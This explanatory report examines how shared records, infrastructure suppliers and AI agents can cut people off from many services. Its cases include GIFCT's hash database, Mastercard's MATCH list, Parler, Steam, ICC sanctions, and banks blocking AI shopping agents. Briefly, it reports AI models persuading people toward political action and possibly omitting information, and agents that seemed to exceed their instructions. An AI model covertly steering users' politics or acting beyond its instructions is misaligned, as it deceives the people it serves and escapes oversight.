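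Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, in which models urged people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Of eight strategies in the second experiment, giving information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. An assistant could therefore affect politics by encouraging one side's supporters to act, without changing anyone's opinion.

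The effects could be smaller in daily use than in these experiments, where the researchers paid people to take part and the models' only task was to win an argument about a political issue. The caterer asks about permits, skims the answer and goes back to work, and she may also hear the other side from friends or the news. But the effects could also be larger, because she might ask the same assistant several questions a day for years and has no reason to expect it to argue for anything.

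Leaving something out doesn't require persuasion. The caterer has no opinion about which permits exist, so an answer that omits one meets no resistance. The experiments measured how much arguments changed people's views, and an omission could matter even if arguments hardly worked.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also consider rival campaigns that have equal access to the best models. The supplier could then favor one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for. A campaign that was refused could use a small open-weight model instead. In the 2025 experiments, selecting such a model's most persuasive replies made it about as persuasive as GPT-4o's August 2024 version. But a person who relies on an assistant for answers may never learn that the supplier has made such a choice.

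## How can shared records shut a person out of many services at once?

A shared record can shut a person out of many services when each service checks the same list and acts on it without judging the case again. This already happens in card payments, in banking and through China's courts. Members of the best-known shared database of terrorist content, by contrast, decide for themselves what to do about a match. Most efforts to combine records from different kinds of business are still pilots.

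### How one entry travels

Suppose a wedding falls through, and a dozen guests who had paid the caterer by card ask their banks to reverse the payments. The caterer's payments provider closes her account and adds her business to a list that other providers check. When she applies to a second provider, its software looks up her name and address, finds the entry and declines her within seconds. The rejection email mentions only "risk criteria". She can appeal, but the second provider can't correct an entry it didn't write. She may apply to several more providers without learning that the first provider's entry led to the refusals.

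If the first provider was wrong about an honest merchant, every provider that follows its entry will repeat the mistake. Similarly, one bad set of game results could count against a job applicant at several of pymetrics's clients.

The effect depends on what the record contains. A shared list of people blocks everyone on it, whatever they do next, whereas a shared list of content blocks particular files, whoever posts them. Pooled price data doesn't identify anyone, but it can leave customers facing the same high price from sellers who should be competing.

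### Terrorist content and "content cartels"

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a non-profit that technology companies set up in 2017. It runs a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints that software computes from files. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes the steps:

1. A member finds, say, a video that glorifies an attack, computes its hash and adds the hash to the database with a label but no user data.
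2. When somebody uploads the video to another member's service, that service computes the hash again and finds the match.
3. The service sends the video to a human reviewer, who applies the service's own rules.

Adding a hash to the shared database does not by itself remove anything from other members' platforms. But each member decides how to use the database, so this protection depends on the member having someone review the matches.

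At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, including 329,000 images and 79,000 videos. One item can have many hashes because people edit and repost it. Material from one killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022 accounts for 119,764 of the hashes. GIFCT had 39 members, up from 33 in its *2024 Annual and Transparency Report* (2025). Anthropic, TikTok, Roblox and four others joined during the year, while X, a founding member, left. The report names 23 platforms and companies that use the database or are connecting to it, some with the same owner, such as Facebook and Instagram.

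The standard critique of such arrangements is *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), by the legal scholar Evelyn Douek. Douek uses the term "content cartels" for platforms that work together to remove content or people without adequate oversight. If one platform wrongly classifies an image as terrorist, the others become much more likely to remove it too. Outsiders can't see what is in the shared database or who added it, so the person affected doesn't know whom to blame. A joint decision also looks more authoritative than one company's opinion.

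Her clearest example of a mistake spreading is from 2008, when the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, added the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions to its list of child abuse images. Internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page, which also stopped most people in the UK from editing anything on Wikipedia.

Terrorism is harder to define than child abuse. In 2019 a French government unit told the Internet Archive to remove more than 500 addresses as "terrorist propaganda", including a page of Project Gutenberg's public-domain books and recordings from the US broadcaster C-SPAN. The request did not pass through GIFCT, so it shows that officials make such mistakes but not that GIFCT's database contains them. Douek also quotes David Kaye, then the UN's expert on free expression, who warned that companies were making subtle legal judgements about matters like the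 "glorification" of terrorism. About three quarters of the behaviour labels in GIFCT's database are for glorification.

Douek also makes a good case for sharing. JustPaste.it, a site where anyone can post text, had one 26-year-old Polish owner when supporters of Islamic State began using it for propaganda. He couldn't read Arabic well enough to moderate the posts, and one option was to remove all Arabic content. Joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic option. YouTube spent more than $100 million on its system for detecting copyright violations, which no small site could afford. Terrorist groups also move between services. When the messaging app Telegram removed Islamic State accounts, the group moved to a service called Riot, and after Riot acted, to a smaller one called TamTam.

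GIFCT has become more open since 2020. It now publishes the size of the database and the share of hashes under each label, and in 2024 it convened a working group of member companies, governments and civil society, led by the US terrorism research centre START. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* says the organisation would carry out the group's recommendations on transparency and accuracy during 2025. But the published figures don't show how many posts members removed because of a match, or how many of those removals were mistakes.

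GIFCT requires its members to hear appeals from users. Someone who wins an appeal gets the post back on that platform, but the hash may stay in the database and keep producing matches on other platforms. Members can record whether they agree with an entry, but by the end of 2025 they had done so for only about 2% of hashes (roughly 48,000). Nearly all of that feedback was favourable. Some entries may be impossible to check because the member that added them has deleted the original file under its privacy rules.

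Platforms can ignore a match, and X could leave the database, so it is not a unified control layer for them. The person whose video matches has neither option and has no dealings with the database.

### Merchants, bank customers and debtors

Lists of people vary a great deal in who can add a name and who can take it off.

| Record | Who adds a name | Known scale | How a name comes off |
|---|---|---|---|
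| Mastercard's MATCH list | A bank or processor that drops a merchant | There seems to be no public count | The company that made the entry withdraws it, or it expires after five years |
| World-Check, a risk database | The database company's researchers | About 2.2 million names in a copy that leaked in 2016 | The company agrees to change it, or the person sues |
| China's list of judgment defaulters | A court | About 8.5 million people in late 2023 | The debtor pays, the listing expires or a court corrects it |
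| Canada's freezes, February 2022 | Police passed names to banks, which also searched their own records | About 280 accounts holding some C$8 million | The emergency order set out no appeal route |

**Merchants.** Mastercard requires the companies that process card payments for merchants to check MATCH before taking on a new merchant. They must also add any merchant they drop for certain reasons, such as fraud, insolvency or too many reversed payments. Mastercard doesn't check whether an entry is accurate, so the caterer would have to persuade the provider that dropped her to correct it, and that provider has little reason to reopen the matter. Processors that specialise in risky merchants may still take her, since a listing isn't a formal ban, but they charge more. She could also take cash or bank transfers, although that might not help a business that sells only online.

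Banks use commercial databases such as World-Check to screen customers for links to crime, terrorism or corruption. In 2014 HSBC closed the account of Finsbury Park Mosque in London, saying only that serving it fell outside the bank's "risk appetite". The mosque later discovered that World-Check had listed it under terrorism. The listing probably led to the closure, but this is not proven because HSBC didn't cite it. The mosque had once been notorious for extremist preaching, but new trustees had taken over in 2005. In 2017 Thomson Reuters, which then owned World-Check, apologised in the High Court and paid the mosque £10,000 in damages plus its costs.

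World-Check tells subscribers to its database to make their own enquiries and not to treat an entry as proof. But a bank may spend more on investigating a small customer than the account earns, while closing the account costs almost nothing. The database's entries can therefore determine most decisions, even though subscribers formally make each one.

Since 2013, China's Supreme People's Court has published a list of people and companies that courts consider able but unwilling to obey a judgment, usually to pay a debt. The list is not the single "social credit score" described in many Western news stories. Airlines, railways, banks and government offices act on it. People on the list can't buy plane or high-speed train tickets, and may be unable to borrow, run a company or send their children to expensive private schools. By the end of 2018, the authorities had blocked about 17.5 million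 attempts to buy plane tickets and 5.5 million to buy high-speed train tickets.

A listing normally lasts two years. A debtor who thinks it is wrong can apply to the court that made it, which has 15 days to review the application. The debtor can then go to the next higher court. On paper, this is a much better appeal process than MATCH offers merchants. But there are far fewer ways around the list, because the state backs it and every airline has to comply.

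In February 2022, the Canadian government used emergency powers against lorry drivers and others who were blockading central Ottawa and several border crossings. An order of 15 February required banks and other financial companies to stop dealing with anyone taking part in the banned protests. The police gave the companies names, and the companies needed no court order to freeze accounts. The order also protected them from lawsuits if they acted in good faith. Some of the frozen accounts were joint ones, so spouses lost access to their money too. The government revoked the order on 23 February.

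In January 2024, Canada's Federal Court ruled that the use of the emergency powers was unreasonable and that the financial order violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in January 2026. The protesters had regained access to their accounts almost two years before the first ruling.

A list of names and a legal duty were enough to make competing Canadian banks act together within days, even though they had no shared database of protesters. An outsider looking for a control layer in January 2022 would have missed this one by comparing only the banks' software suppliers.

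### Rents and RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage private lease data and that its software used the pooled data to recommend what each should charge.

A landlord with empty flats normally has to guess what tenants pay in the building across the street. If that building advertises flats at $1,850, the landlord may cut the rent to $1,800. But if the software has records showing that tenants there actually pay $1,950, it can recommend holding out for more. Tenants lose the benefit of competition even if each landlord follows the advice out of self-interest and never talks to another landlord.

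RealPage denied wrongdoing and settled the case in November 2025. It agreed that its software would not use competitors' private data to calculate rents, and that any such data used to train its models would be at least 12 months old. It also accepted a court-appointed monitor, but it paid no fine and did not admit wrongdoing. The settlement didn't decide whether the earlier system was illegal.

Landlords could reject RealPage's rent recommendations, so the company did not fully control rents. But it could change the calculation for all its customers at once, and a tenant who turned down one building could easily find the next one using the same software. Tenants had no entry to correct and nobody to appeal to, since accurate data could still raise their rent.

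### Identity and age checks

Many platforms now pay another company to check their users' identity or age. After Britain's rules on age checks took effect in July 2025, Reddit used Persona, Discord used k-ID, and Bluesky used a service owned by the games company Epic. A user typically shows an identity document or lets software estimate their age from a photo of their face, and the platform learns whether they passed.

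The same error can affect someone on several platforms even if the vendor keeps no list. If software mistakes a 25-year-old for a 16-year-old, it may well do so again on the next platform that uses it. Showing an identity document usually fixes this, but some people have none or don't want to hand it over. In October 2025, Discord said hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor. Some of those users had sent the documents to appeal a decision about their age.

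A vendor could also count a failed check on one service against the same person on another. The British cases are not evidence that any vendor has done this. British platforms use several vendors, which makes the market less concentrated than it would be if they had all picked the same one.

### What AI adds

*Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (Thorley, 2023) explains the two kinds of hash that GIFCT uses. A cryptographic hash matches only identical files, so changing a single pixel prevents a match. A locality-sensitive hash gives similar files similar fingerprints. For example, Meta's PDQ method turns an image into a string of 256 ones and zeros, and two images match if their strings differ in only a few places. Allowing more differences catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated images.

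This matching needs no advanced AI, but like an AI classifier, it doesn't take account of why somebody posted an image. If a newspaper prints a still from an attacker's video, the still may match the attacker's own copy. A human reviewer would see the difference, but software acting alone might not. Thorley, then GIFCT's director of technology, also warned that AI might be able to reconstruct content from some kinds of hash, which would weaken the privacy hashes are meant to provide.

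A classifier can flag files that nobody has seen before, not only those on a shared list. Tech Against Terrorism, which runs a separate list of 213,512 hashed items, already uses machine learning for some of its classification. By contrast, IWF's *All-time hash data* says that people grade every image and video on IWF's list, including 514,831 in 2025. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual Member Forum* (2025), participants discussed using a shared collection of terrorist audio to train classifiers, but GIFCT has not announced such a system.

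Fraud scores become riskier when providers turn them into entries on a shared list. Suppose 100 of 100,000 merchants are fraudsters, and a model flags 90 of them along with 1% of the honest merchants, or 999. If a provider uses the scores only to decide whom to investigate, its staff can clear most of the honest merchants. If it instead drops all 1,089 flagged merchants and puts them on a shared list, the next provider sees an entry for suspected fraud against each one and can't tell that it is based only on a model's score.

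Companies have begun to share signals about accounts as well as files. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child abuse, runs Lantern, a programme through which platforms tell each other about accounts that broke their rules. INHOPE (2026), a network of hotlines for reporting child abuse images, says that Block, the owner of Square and Cash App, has taken part in a Lantern pilot for financial companies. So a signal from a social network could eventually affect whether someone can take payments, though INHOPE doesn't say that this has happened.

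The Global Signal Exchange, which collects reports of online scams, is at a similar stage. Emily Taylor, chief executive of OXIL, which owns and manages the exchange, told New Business that shared signals had already led to disabled accounts, and that OXIL was in "positive discussions" with major banks and payment brands. There are strong reasons for both projects, because criminals who lose one account open another elsewhere. Sharing records would make that harder, but a wrongly flagged person would find it just as hard to start again.

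*Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) gives a framework for how such combinations build up inside the largest companies. It divides the data behind AI systems into four kinds: what a company collects from its own users, what it licenses, what it takes from the public web, and what AI models generate. Each kind makes the others more useful. A company then gains power by holding data, setting the terms on which others can use it, and running products that produce more of it.

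Radsch's main case is Google, which a US court found to have an illegal monopoly in search. Google uses search data to improve its AI products, and she argues that the court's remedies did little to restrict this. She also says that publishers can't effectively keep their pages out of Google's AI answers without risking their place in its search results. The caterer would likewise have to let Google's AI use her menus and prices to stay visible to customers.

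Radsch writes about competition between companies and presents no evidence that anyone has combined records to shut out individuals. She also weakens the more alarming reading by reporting that exclusive deals between AI companies and data owners are "extraordinarily rare" and that some scholars think rivals can often find substitutes for the data they lack.

The nearest documented case of an individual losing several services at once involves a single company rather than records shared between companies. In 2022, a father in San Francisco told The New York Times that Google's software had flagged photos of his young son, taken for a doctor, as child abuse. He lost his email, stored photos and phone service, all of which Google provided. The police cleared him, but Google didn't restore the account.

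## Who can cut a speaker or a seller off from infrastructure?

Many companies can each cut off a website, an app or a shop without consulting the others. In 2021 several did this to the social network Parler, which took five weeks to come back. A government can do more with one order, as officials of the International Criminal Court found in 2025. AI agents that shop and pay for people are becoming another place where sellers can be refused, though so far the more visible cases have been large sites blocking agents.

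### The layers under a website

If the caterer opens her own website and app so that no social network can silence her, she still depends on a stack of suppliers, most of which her customers never see.

| Layer | What it does for her | What a refusal stops | What she could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Shows her page and posts | That page | Join another, without her followers |
| App store | Puts her app on phones | New installations and updates | Send people to her website |
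| Cloud host | Runs the site and stores its data | The website and the app together | Move to another host, which may take weeks |
| Traffic protection | Absorbs floods of junk requests | Her defence against attackers | Hire one of a few companies that can absorb large attacks |
| Payment network | Carries card payments | Card sales wherever she sells | Take cash or bank transfers |
| Domain name | Points her address to the right computers | The address, and the links and email that use it | Transfer the name or start a new one |
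| Internet access | Connects her and her visitors | Her connection, or every visitor who uses that provider | Find another provider that serves the area |

A platform can delete one post, but a host usually deals only with the customer who runs the site, so it must either persuade that customer to delete the post or switch off the whole site. Refusing service at the infrastructure level therefore tends to remove more material, including lawful material.

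Pixel Envy's *Concentrated Influence in the Internet's Stack, Not Just Platforms*, a blog post responding to a Washington Post guide to infrastructure companies, argues that power becomes more concentrated towards the bottom of the stack, so companies there should need stronger reasons to cut someone off. This is a sound rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. Hundreds of companies sell domain names, although a single company, Verisign, runs the central register of all names ending in .com. The post also points out that there are many payment processors besides the famous ones, but that a card payment passes through other companies that have very little competition. A seller could replace her processor and still need Visa and Mastercard.

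One person can sometimes decide to cut off a site. In 2017 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer as a customer. He told his staff that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to kick it off the internet, and that nobody should have that power.

### Parler, January 2021

Parler was a social network with light moderation, popular with supporters of Donald Trump. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Google removed Parler's app from its store on 8 January, and Apple did the same the next day. Amazon's cloud business, which hosted the site, told Parler that it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence over several weeks and would suspend the account. The site went down early on 11 January. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, said that text-message services, email providers and even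 its lawyers had dropped the company on the same day.

Parler found substitutes one layer at a time. It moved its domain name to Epik, a company known for accepting customers that others refused. By 17 January it had a holding page up, with traffic protection from the Russian-owned firm DDoS-Guard. The network returned on 15 February, after 35 days offline, hosted by a small company called SkySilk. Apple readmitted the app in May 2021 and Google in September 2022.

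To meet Apple's conditions, Parler agreed to hide posts labelled as hate speech in its iPhone app, though people could still click through to them on its website. Parler bought the labels from Hive, which also supplies Bluesky's image scores. Apple and Hive together set a limit on speech that Parler had not wanted.

Parler sued Amazon, alleging that Amazon had acted to help Twitter, which was Parler's rival and Amazon's customer. On 21 January 2021 a federal judge called the evidence for this claim "dwindlingly slight" and refused to order Amazon to restore the site. The public record is consistent with several companies reacting separately to the same event and to each other's announcements. None of them could have ordered the others to act, and each could have kept Parler as a customer. Amazon's decision did the most damage because Parler had no second host ready for its website. Anyone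 reading Parler's hosting contract in December 2020 could have seen that Amazon was able to take the site offline.

### Steam and itch.io, July 2025

Valve's Steam is the largest shop for computer games, and itch.io is a smaller one popular with independent developers. On 11 July 2025 the Australian campaign group Collective Shout published an open letter asking Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies to stop serving both shops, which sold games depicting rape and incest.

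Within days Steam banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks and banks, and removed hundreds of games. Valve explained that losing payment methods would stop customers from buying anything else on Steam. Early that month, PayPal had already told Valve that a bank handling some currencies was immediately ending all Steam transactions, which left Steam customers able to use PayPal in only six currencies.

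On about 23 July itch.io went further and removed all adult work from its search and browsing pages, including work that broke no rules, while it checked what its payment processors would accept. It began relisting free adult games on 31 July. Paid games were harder to restore because Stripe, a payment processor, said its banking partners' restrictions prevented it from supporting sexually explicit material. Itch.io started looking for other processors, whereas Steam had kept its own by removing the games.

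A made-up example shows why a vague threat was enough. If the disputed games bring in 0.1% of a shop's revenue and the payment methods at risk handle 70%, keeping the games lowers the shop's expected revenue once the chance of losing those methods exceeds about 1 in 700.

Mastercard and Valve disagreed about who had decided. Mastercard said on 1 August that it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction, and that its network allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had spoken to the processors and their banks, which then rejected Steam's policy of selling whatever was legal. Valve said they cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could, in Mastercard's sole judgement, damage its reputation.

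That rule comes close to a unified control layer because one company writes it, it binds merchants through all of their banks, and a shop that wants card payments can't easily leave. But the rule is so vague that banks and processors have to guess what Mastercard would object to, and they gain little by interpreting it permissively. A game can therefore be removed without any single company having ordered it. This made it hard for a developer whose game vanished to hold anyone responsible, since every company in the chain could say another was responsible.

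### Court officials under US sanctions

On 6 February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on staff of the International Criminal Court over its warrants for Israeli leaders and its past investigation of US personnel. By the end of the year his administration had sanctioned eleven judges and prosecutors. Anyone under US jurisdiction who provides them with money, goods or services risks prosecution.

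The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider, and that British banks had blocked his accounts. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, but that it had been in touch with the court during the process that led to the official's disconnection. Both accounts can be true, since Khan could have lost his email while the court kept its service.

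The effects went beyond work. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge listed in August 2025, told Le Monde that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France a few hours after he made it. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, told the Associated Press that she lost the use of her credit cards, that e-books she had bought disappeared from her device, and that Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her.

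A listed official can still pay in cash or use a European bank willing to keep the account, and the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German package built from open-source programs. But banks outside the United States may also drop a listed person because they need access to dollars and American partners. The listings had no set end date.

In this case the US government controlled the outcome, because Expedia, Amazon and the card companies all obeyed it. No shared database or model caused their decisions, and probably none of them objected to the judge's hotel booking. As with Canada's account freezes in 2022, the companies acted alike because of a legal duty, but the US duty affected a French judge booking a French hotel because the companies involved were American.

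### An agent between buyer and seller

An AI agent adds another company to the chain between buyer and seller. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to arrange lunch for forty people on Friday. The agent compares caterers, fills in a booking form, pays with a stored card and adds the delivery to the office calendar. A caterer could lose this order regardless of her food if the agent leaves her out of its comparison, the bank refuses a payment that software initiated, or the booking site that lists her blocks agents.

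*AI agents*, a July 2026 opinion from France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, puts the combined market share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84%. According to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hold 84%* (2026), that figure comes from Sensor Tower data on worldwide use in May, and the regulator says that buying through an agent was not yet available in France. The share therefore shows which companies own the products people talk to, but is weak evidence of who places orders. Agents and assistants send French shopping sites less than 5% of their traffic, a share the regulator thinks could reach 20–25% by 2030.

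The regulator also put 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their APIs. PPC Land reports that ChatGPT used the discussion site Reddit for 87.4% of the questions about what to buy but cited it in only 1.0% of those answers. When asked how to complete a purchase, Gemini relied on the price-comparison site Idealo for 87.0% of questions, far more than ChatGPT did. So a seller missing from one assistant's answers may still appear in the other's, but she can't tell from the citations why an agent left her out. The regulator cautions that the test was not statistically significant.

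### Amazon against Perplexity and Meta

The longest legal fight concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, whose built-in assistant can shop for the user. Amazon wanted Comet off its site and argued that companies that buy on a customer's behalf should identify themselves and accept a seller's refusal, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It sued in November 2025. Perplexity answered that Amazon really objected to shoppers who "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports.

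In March 2026 a federal judge in California barred the assistant from Amazon, but an appeals court put the order on hold within days and overturned it on 4 August. The decision turned on how the software works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out:

1. The browser on the user's own computer loads the Amazon page.
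2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as which button to press.
4. The assistant carries it out in the browser, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban.

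The ruling is a limited victory for agents because the court left open claims under contract law and other laws. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman points to a footnote that leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service for users. The shopper may be responsible for the agent's visit if Perplexity is not.

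Amazon soon used those terms against Meta's agent, Muse, which launched on 8 September 2026 and within a week was the most popular free app in Apple's US store. By 20 September Amazon was warning Muse users that access by an unauthorised agent broke its conditions. According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said earlier that Muse can use the login details without seeing them, asks before sensitive actions, and runs in a secure virtual machine (a computer simulated on another computer). If that machine runs on Meta's servers, the August ruling may not protect Meta, since Perplexity won on the ground that its own servers never accessed Amazon's.

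Amazon has commercial reasons too. In May 2026 it put its own assistant in its search bar by default. It also has a feature that buys from other companies' sites. Amazon says this feature identifies itself and lets brands opt out, which suggests Amazon does not ask them first.

### Banks refuse outside agents

On 13 October 2026 Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said that the bank would not let in every outside AI agent, because there could be thousands of "rogue agents". According to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026), an agent may not log in with a customer's password, send money or pay bills. It can still read some data, such as balances, through an approved intermediary like Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts.

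Other banks took similar steps, but their measures differ, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Citi allows agents limited read access through approved providers. Morgan Stanley blocks outside agents but says it has seen no rogue ones on its systems. The brokerage Charles Schwab blocks Muse and others, but its chief executive put attempts at only "tens and twenties" a week. The reports describe agents that contacted call centres or seemed to exceed their instructions, but do not establish widespread losses.

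The security worry is reasonable. A bank can't easily tell whether a customer or a program entered a correct password, and nobody has settled who pays when an agent sends money by mistake. But banks could also lose deposits to agents that work well, because an agent could move savings to whichever account pays the most interest. Bank shares came under pressure in September for this reason. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, that moves a customer's money to earn more.

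There is no evidence that the banks agreed on this. They face the same fraud risk and the same threat to their cheap deposits, which is enough to explain their similar rules. Either way, several large banks will refuse a customer who wants an AI agent to pay a caterer's invoice from a current account.

### Lock-in or a divided market

Max von Thun, European director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly research group, expects AI agents to concentrate power more than chatbots have. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (November 2026), he argues that people can switch chatbots easily because the underlying models are increasingly interchangeable. An agent learns its user's habits, makes deals with brands, and connects to the user's bank, calendar, email and social media. Someone who switches agents has to rebuild all of that. The agent's owner could then charge sellers high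 commissions, impose terms on them and collect data on their trade.

Von Thun adds that Google, Meta and Microsoft start with an advantage because they bundle their agents with services people already use. The French regulator agrees that switching is difficult and recommends letting people take their data to another agent. Von Thun concedes that the market is still competitive and that many of the harms are only beginning to emerge. He gives no figures on how often people change agents.

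The blocking of agents in 2026 counts against the strongest version of his prediction. An agent that can't shop at Amazon or move money at JPMorgan is hardly a gateway to everything, and it has fewer connections to lose. In The Journal, the Irish commentator Steve Dempsey compares the result to video streaming, where viewers ended up paying for several services because each studio kept its own films. He lists Yelp, which admits agents only through a paid licence, and Delta Air Lines, which has stopped them from booking flights. Meta has deals with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, but it also shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp. It then offered them access for a fee, which the European Commission found had the same effect as the ban.

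The danger von Thun describes remains in a divided market, because the companies able to refuse an agent are large. Amazon can turn Muse away and still expect shoppers to visit, but if the caterer turns away the agent that half the offices in town use, she loses their orders. An agent's owner might therefore have a great deal of power over her even if it has little over Amazon. Exclusive deals could make this worse, since Meta is more likely than a start-up to get one with Walmart.

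Companies that supply foundation models or operating systems can also shut out agent makers. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* points out that agent makers rely on other companies' foundation models, and that those companies could later degrade their access. On Android phones, an agent needs features that let users summon it and let it act on what is on the screen. In April 2026 the European Commission drafted rules requiring Google to share these features with rivals. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, describes the rules as well targeted.

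### What common protocols open up

Without a common format, every agent maker has to build a separate connection to every shop or have its agent click through web pages like a person. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google and Shopify developed with several retailers and launched in January 2026, gives agents and shops a standard way to connect. A shop publishes a file at a fixed address on its website that lists what it supports, such as checkout, delivery, discounts and certain payment methods. The agent has a similar list, and the two use whatever appears on both. In the example on Shopify's *Universal Commerce Protocol* page, the shop supports discounts and the agent does not, so the agent can complete a purchase but can't apply a discount code.

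OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched a rival, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. Shops had to apply to join and submit their product lists. The protocol was designed to let people buy inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI narrowed it to finding products in March 2026, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *How Does Agentic Commerce Work?* Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce* reports that few people had used the checkout, and PPC Land reports that Walmart's conversion rate through it was a third of the rate for ordinary links to its site. OpenAI did not gain control over where its hundreds of millions of weekly users paid.

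UCP could help the caterer, who can't negotiate with six agent makers but could publish one file. It could help a small agent maker in the same way. But few websites used it early on. A scan of more than three million websites in May 2026 found the file on 26.

The protocol gives nobody a right of access. An agent can read the caterer's file and still recommend someone else, and a shop can refuse an agent that follows the format. Amazon joined the council that steers UCP in April 2026 and blocked Muse five months later. *The Agentic Commerce Frontier* (2026), a newsletter, infers from Amazon's membership that the standard poses little threat to the largest shop. That is plausible, though Amazon may also have joined to monitor Google. Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined too, which makes it harder for one company to shape the standard to suit itself than if Google ran it alone, but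 the caterer has no seat on the council.

Common formats may also make refusal easier. Schwab plans to let agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, but only to read balances and do research. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* attributes this limit to Schwab's own permissions, not the protocol. Once agents identify themselves, as Amazon wants, a site can admit some, charge others and block the rest. JPMorgan has already done something similar with data. Its 2025 dispute with Plaid ended with Plaid agreeing to pay for access.

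## How could one actor gain control of what many services share?

An owner, a government or an insider could take control of a shared component, and a supplier's defaults could steer many services even if nobody intended it. Each step has happened somewhere, but outside China there is no documented case of all of them happening together around an AI model. In 2026 the US government tried to dictate terms to one model maker, which refused and went to court.

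### Five links

The worry about a unified control layer depends on a chain of five claims:

1. Many services depend on a few suppliers.
2. A supplier can change its component remotely, for all of them.
3. One actor can tell the supplier what to change.
4. The people affected don't notice the change, or can't stop it.
5. The position protects itself, because the actor can use it against rivals, critics or regulators.

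If services also can't easily leave, the first three links are enough for a control layer. The other two determine whether it lasts.

If each of the five claims independently has an 80% chance of being true, the whole chain has about a one-in-three chance of holding (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 50% each, that falls to about 3%. People who disagree only moderately about each link can therefore disagree tenfold about the danger. But the links aren't independent. Someone who can direct the assistant that most journalists use is also in a good position to keep a change quiet, so the third link makes the last two more likely.

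The evidence is strongest for the first two links, and the third is much more doubtful. Jigsaw retrained Perspective for every publisher and forum that used it, and OpenAI's changes to its GPT-3.5 access points affected hundreds of applications. The second link does not hold for a service that runs its own copy of an open-weight model.

### One owner, several layers

Elon Musk owns more kinds of components than he did two years ago. In February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI, which had already merged with the social network X. Scientific American's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI* notes that this put X, the chatbot Grok and the satellite internet service Starlink under one owner. In August SpaceX also bought Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*. The same article reports that Starlink has 13.6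 million subscribers.

Few people inside SpaceX could overrule Elon Musk. He held 85.1% of the company's votes before it sold shares to the public in June, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). In its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for that sale, SpaceX warned investors that he would still decide shareholder votes and elect a majority of the board. In October he confirmed that SpaceX and Tesla had set up committees to discuss a merger, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026).

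However, the public knows that X and Grok belong to Musk, so they aren't a case of apparently independent companies with a hidden common owner. SpaceX does share computing power with separate companies, renting data centres to Anthropic, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Reflection AI, a smaller model maker. It can threaten to cut these customers off, but it can't rewrite their models' answers. Cutting them off would also lose SpaceX money. Anthropic's contract is worth $1.25 billion a month, which over a quarter would be about half of the $7.56 billion that SpaceX's AI business took in between July and September.

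Starlink is a better example of an owner's direct power over infrastructure. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in 2022, and that soldiers lost their connections. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If it is right, one man cut off part of a service that an army depended on, without warning its soldiers.

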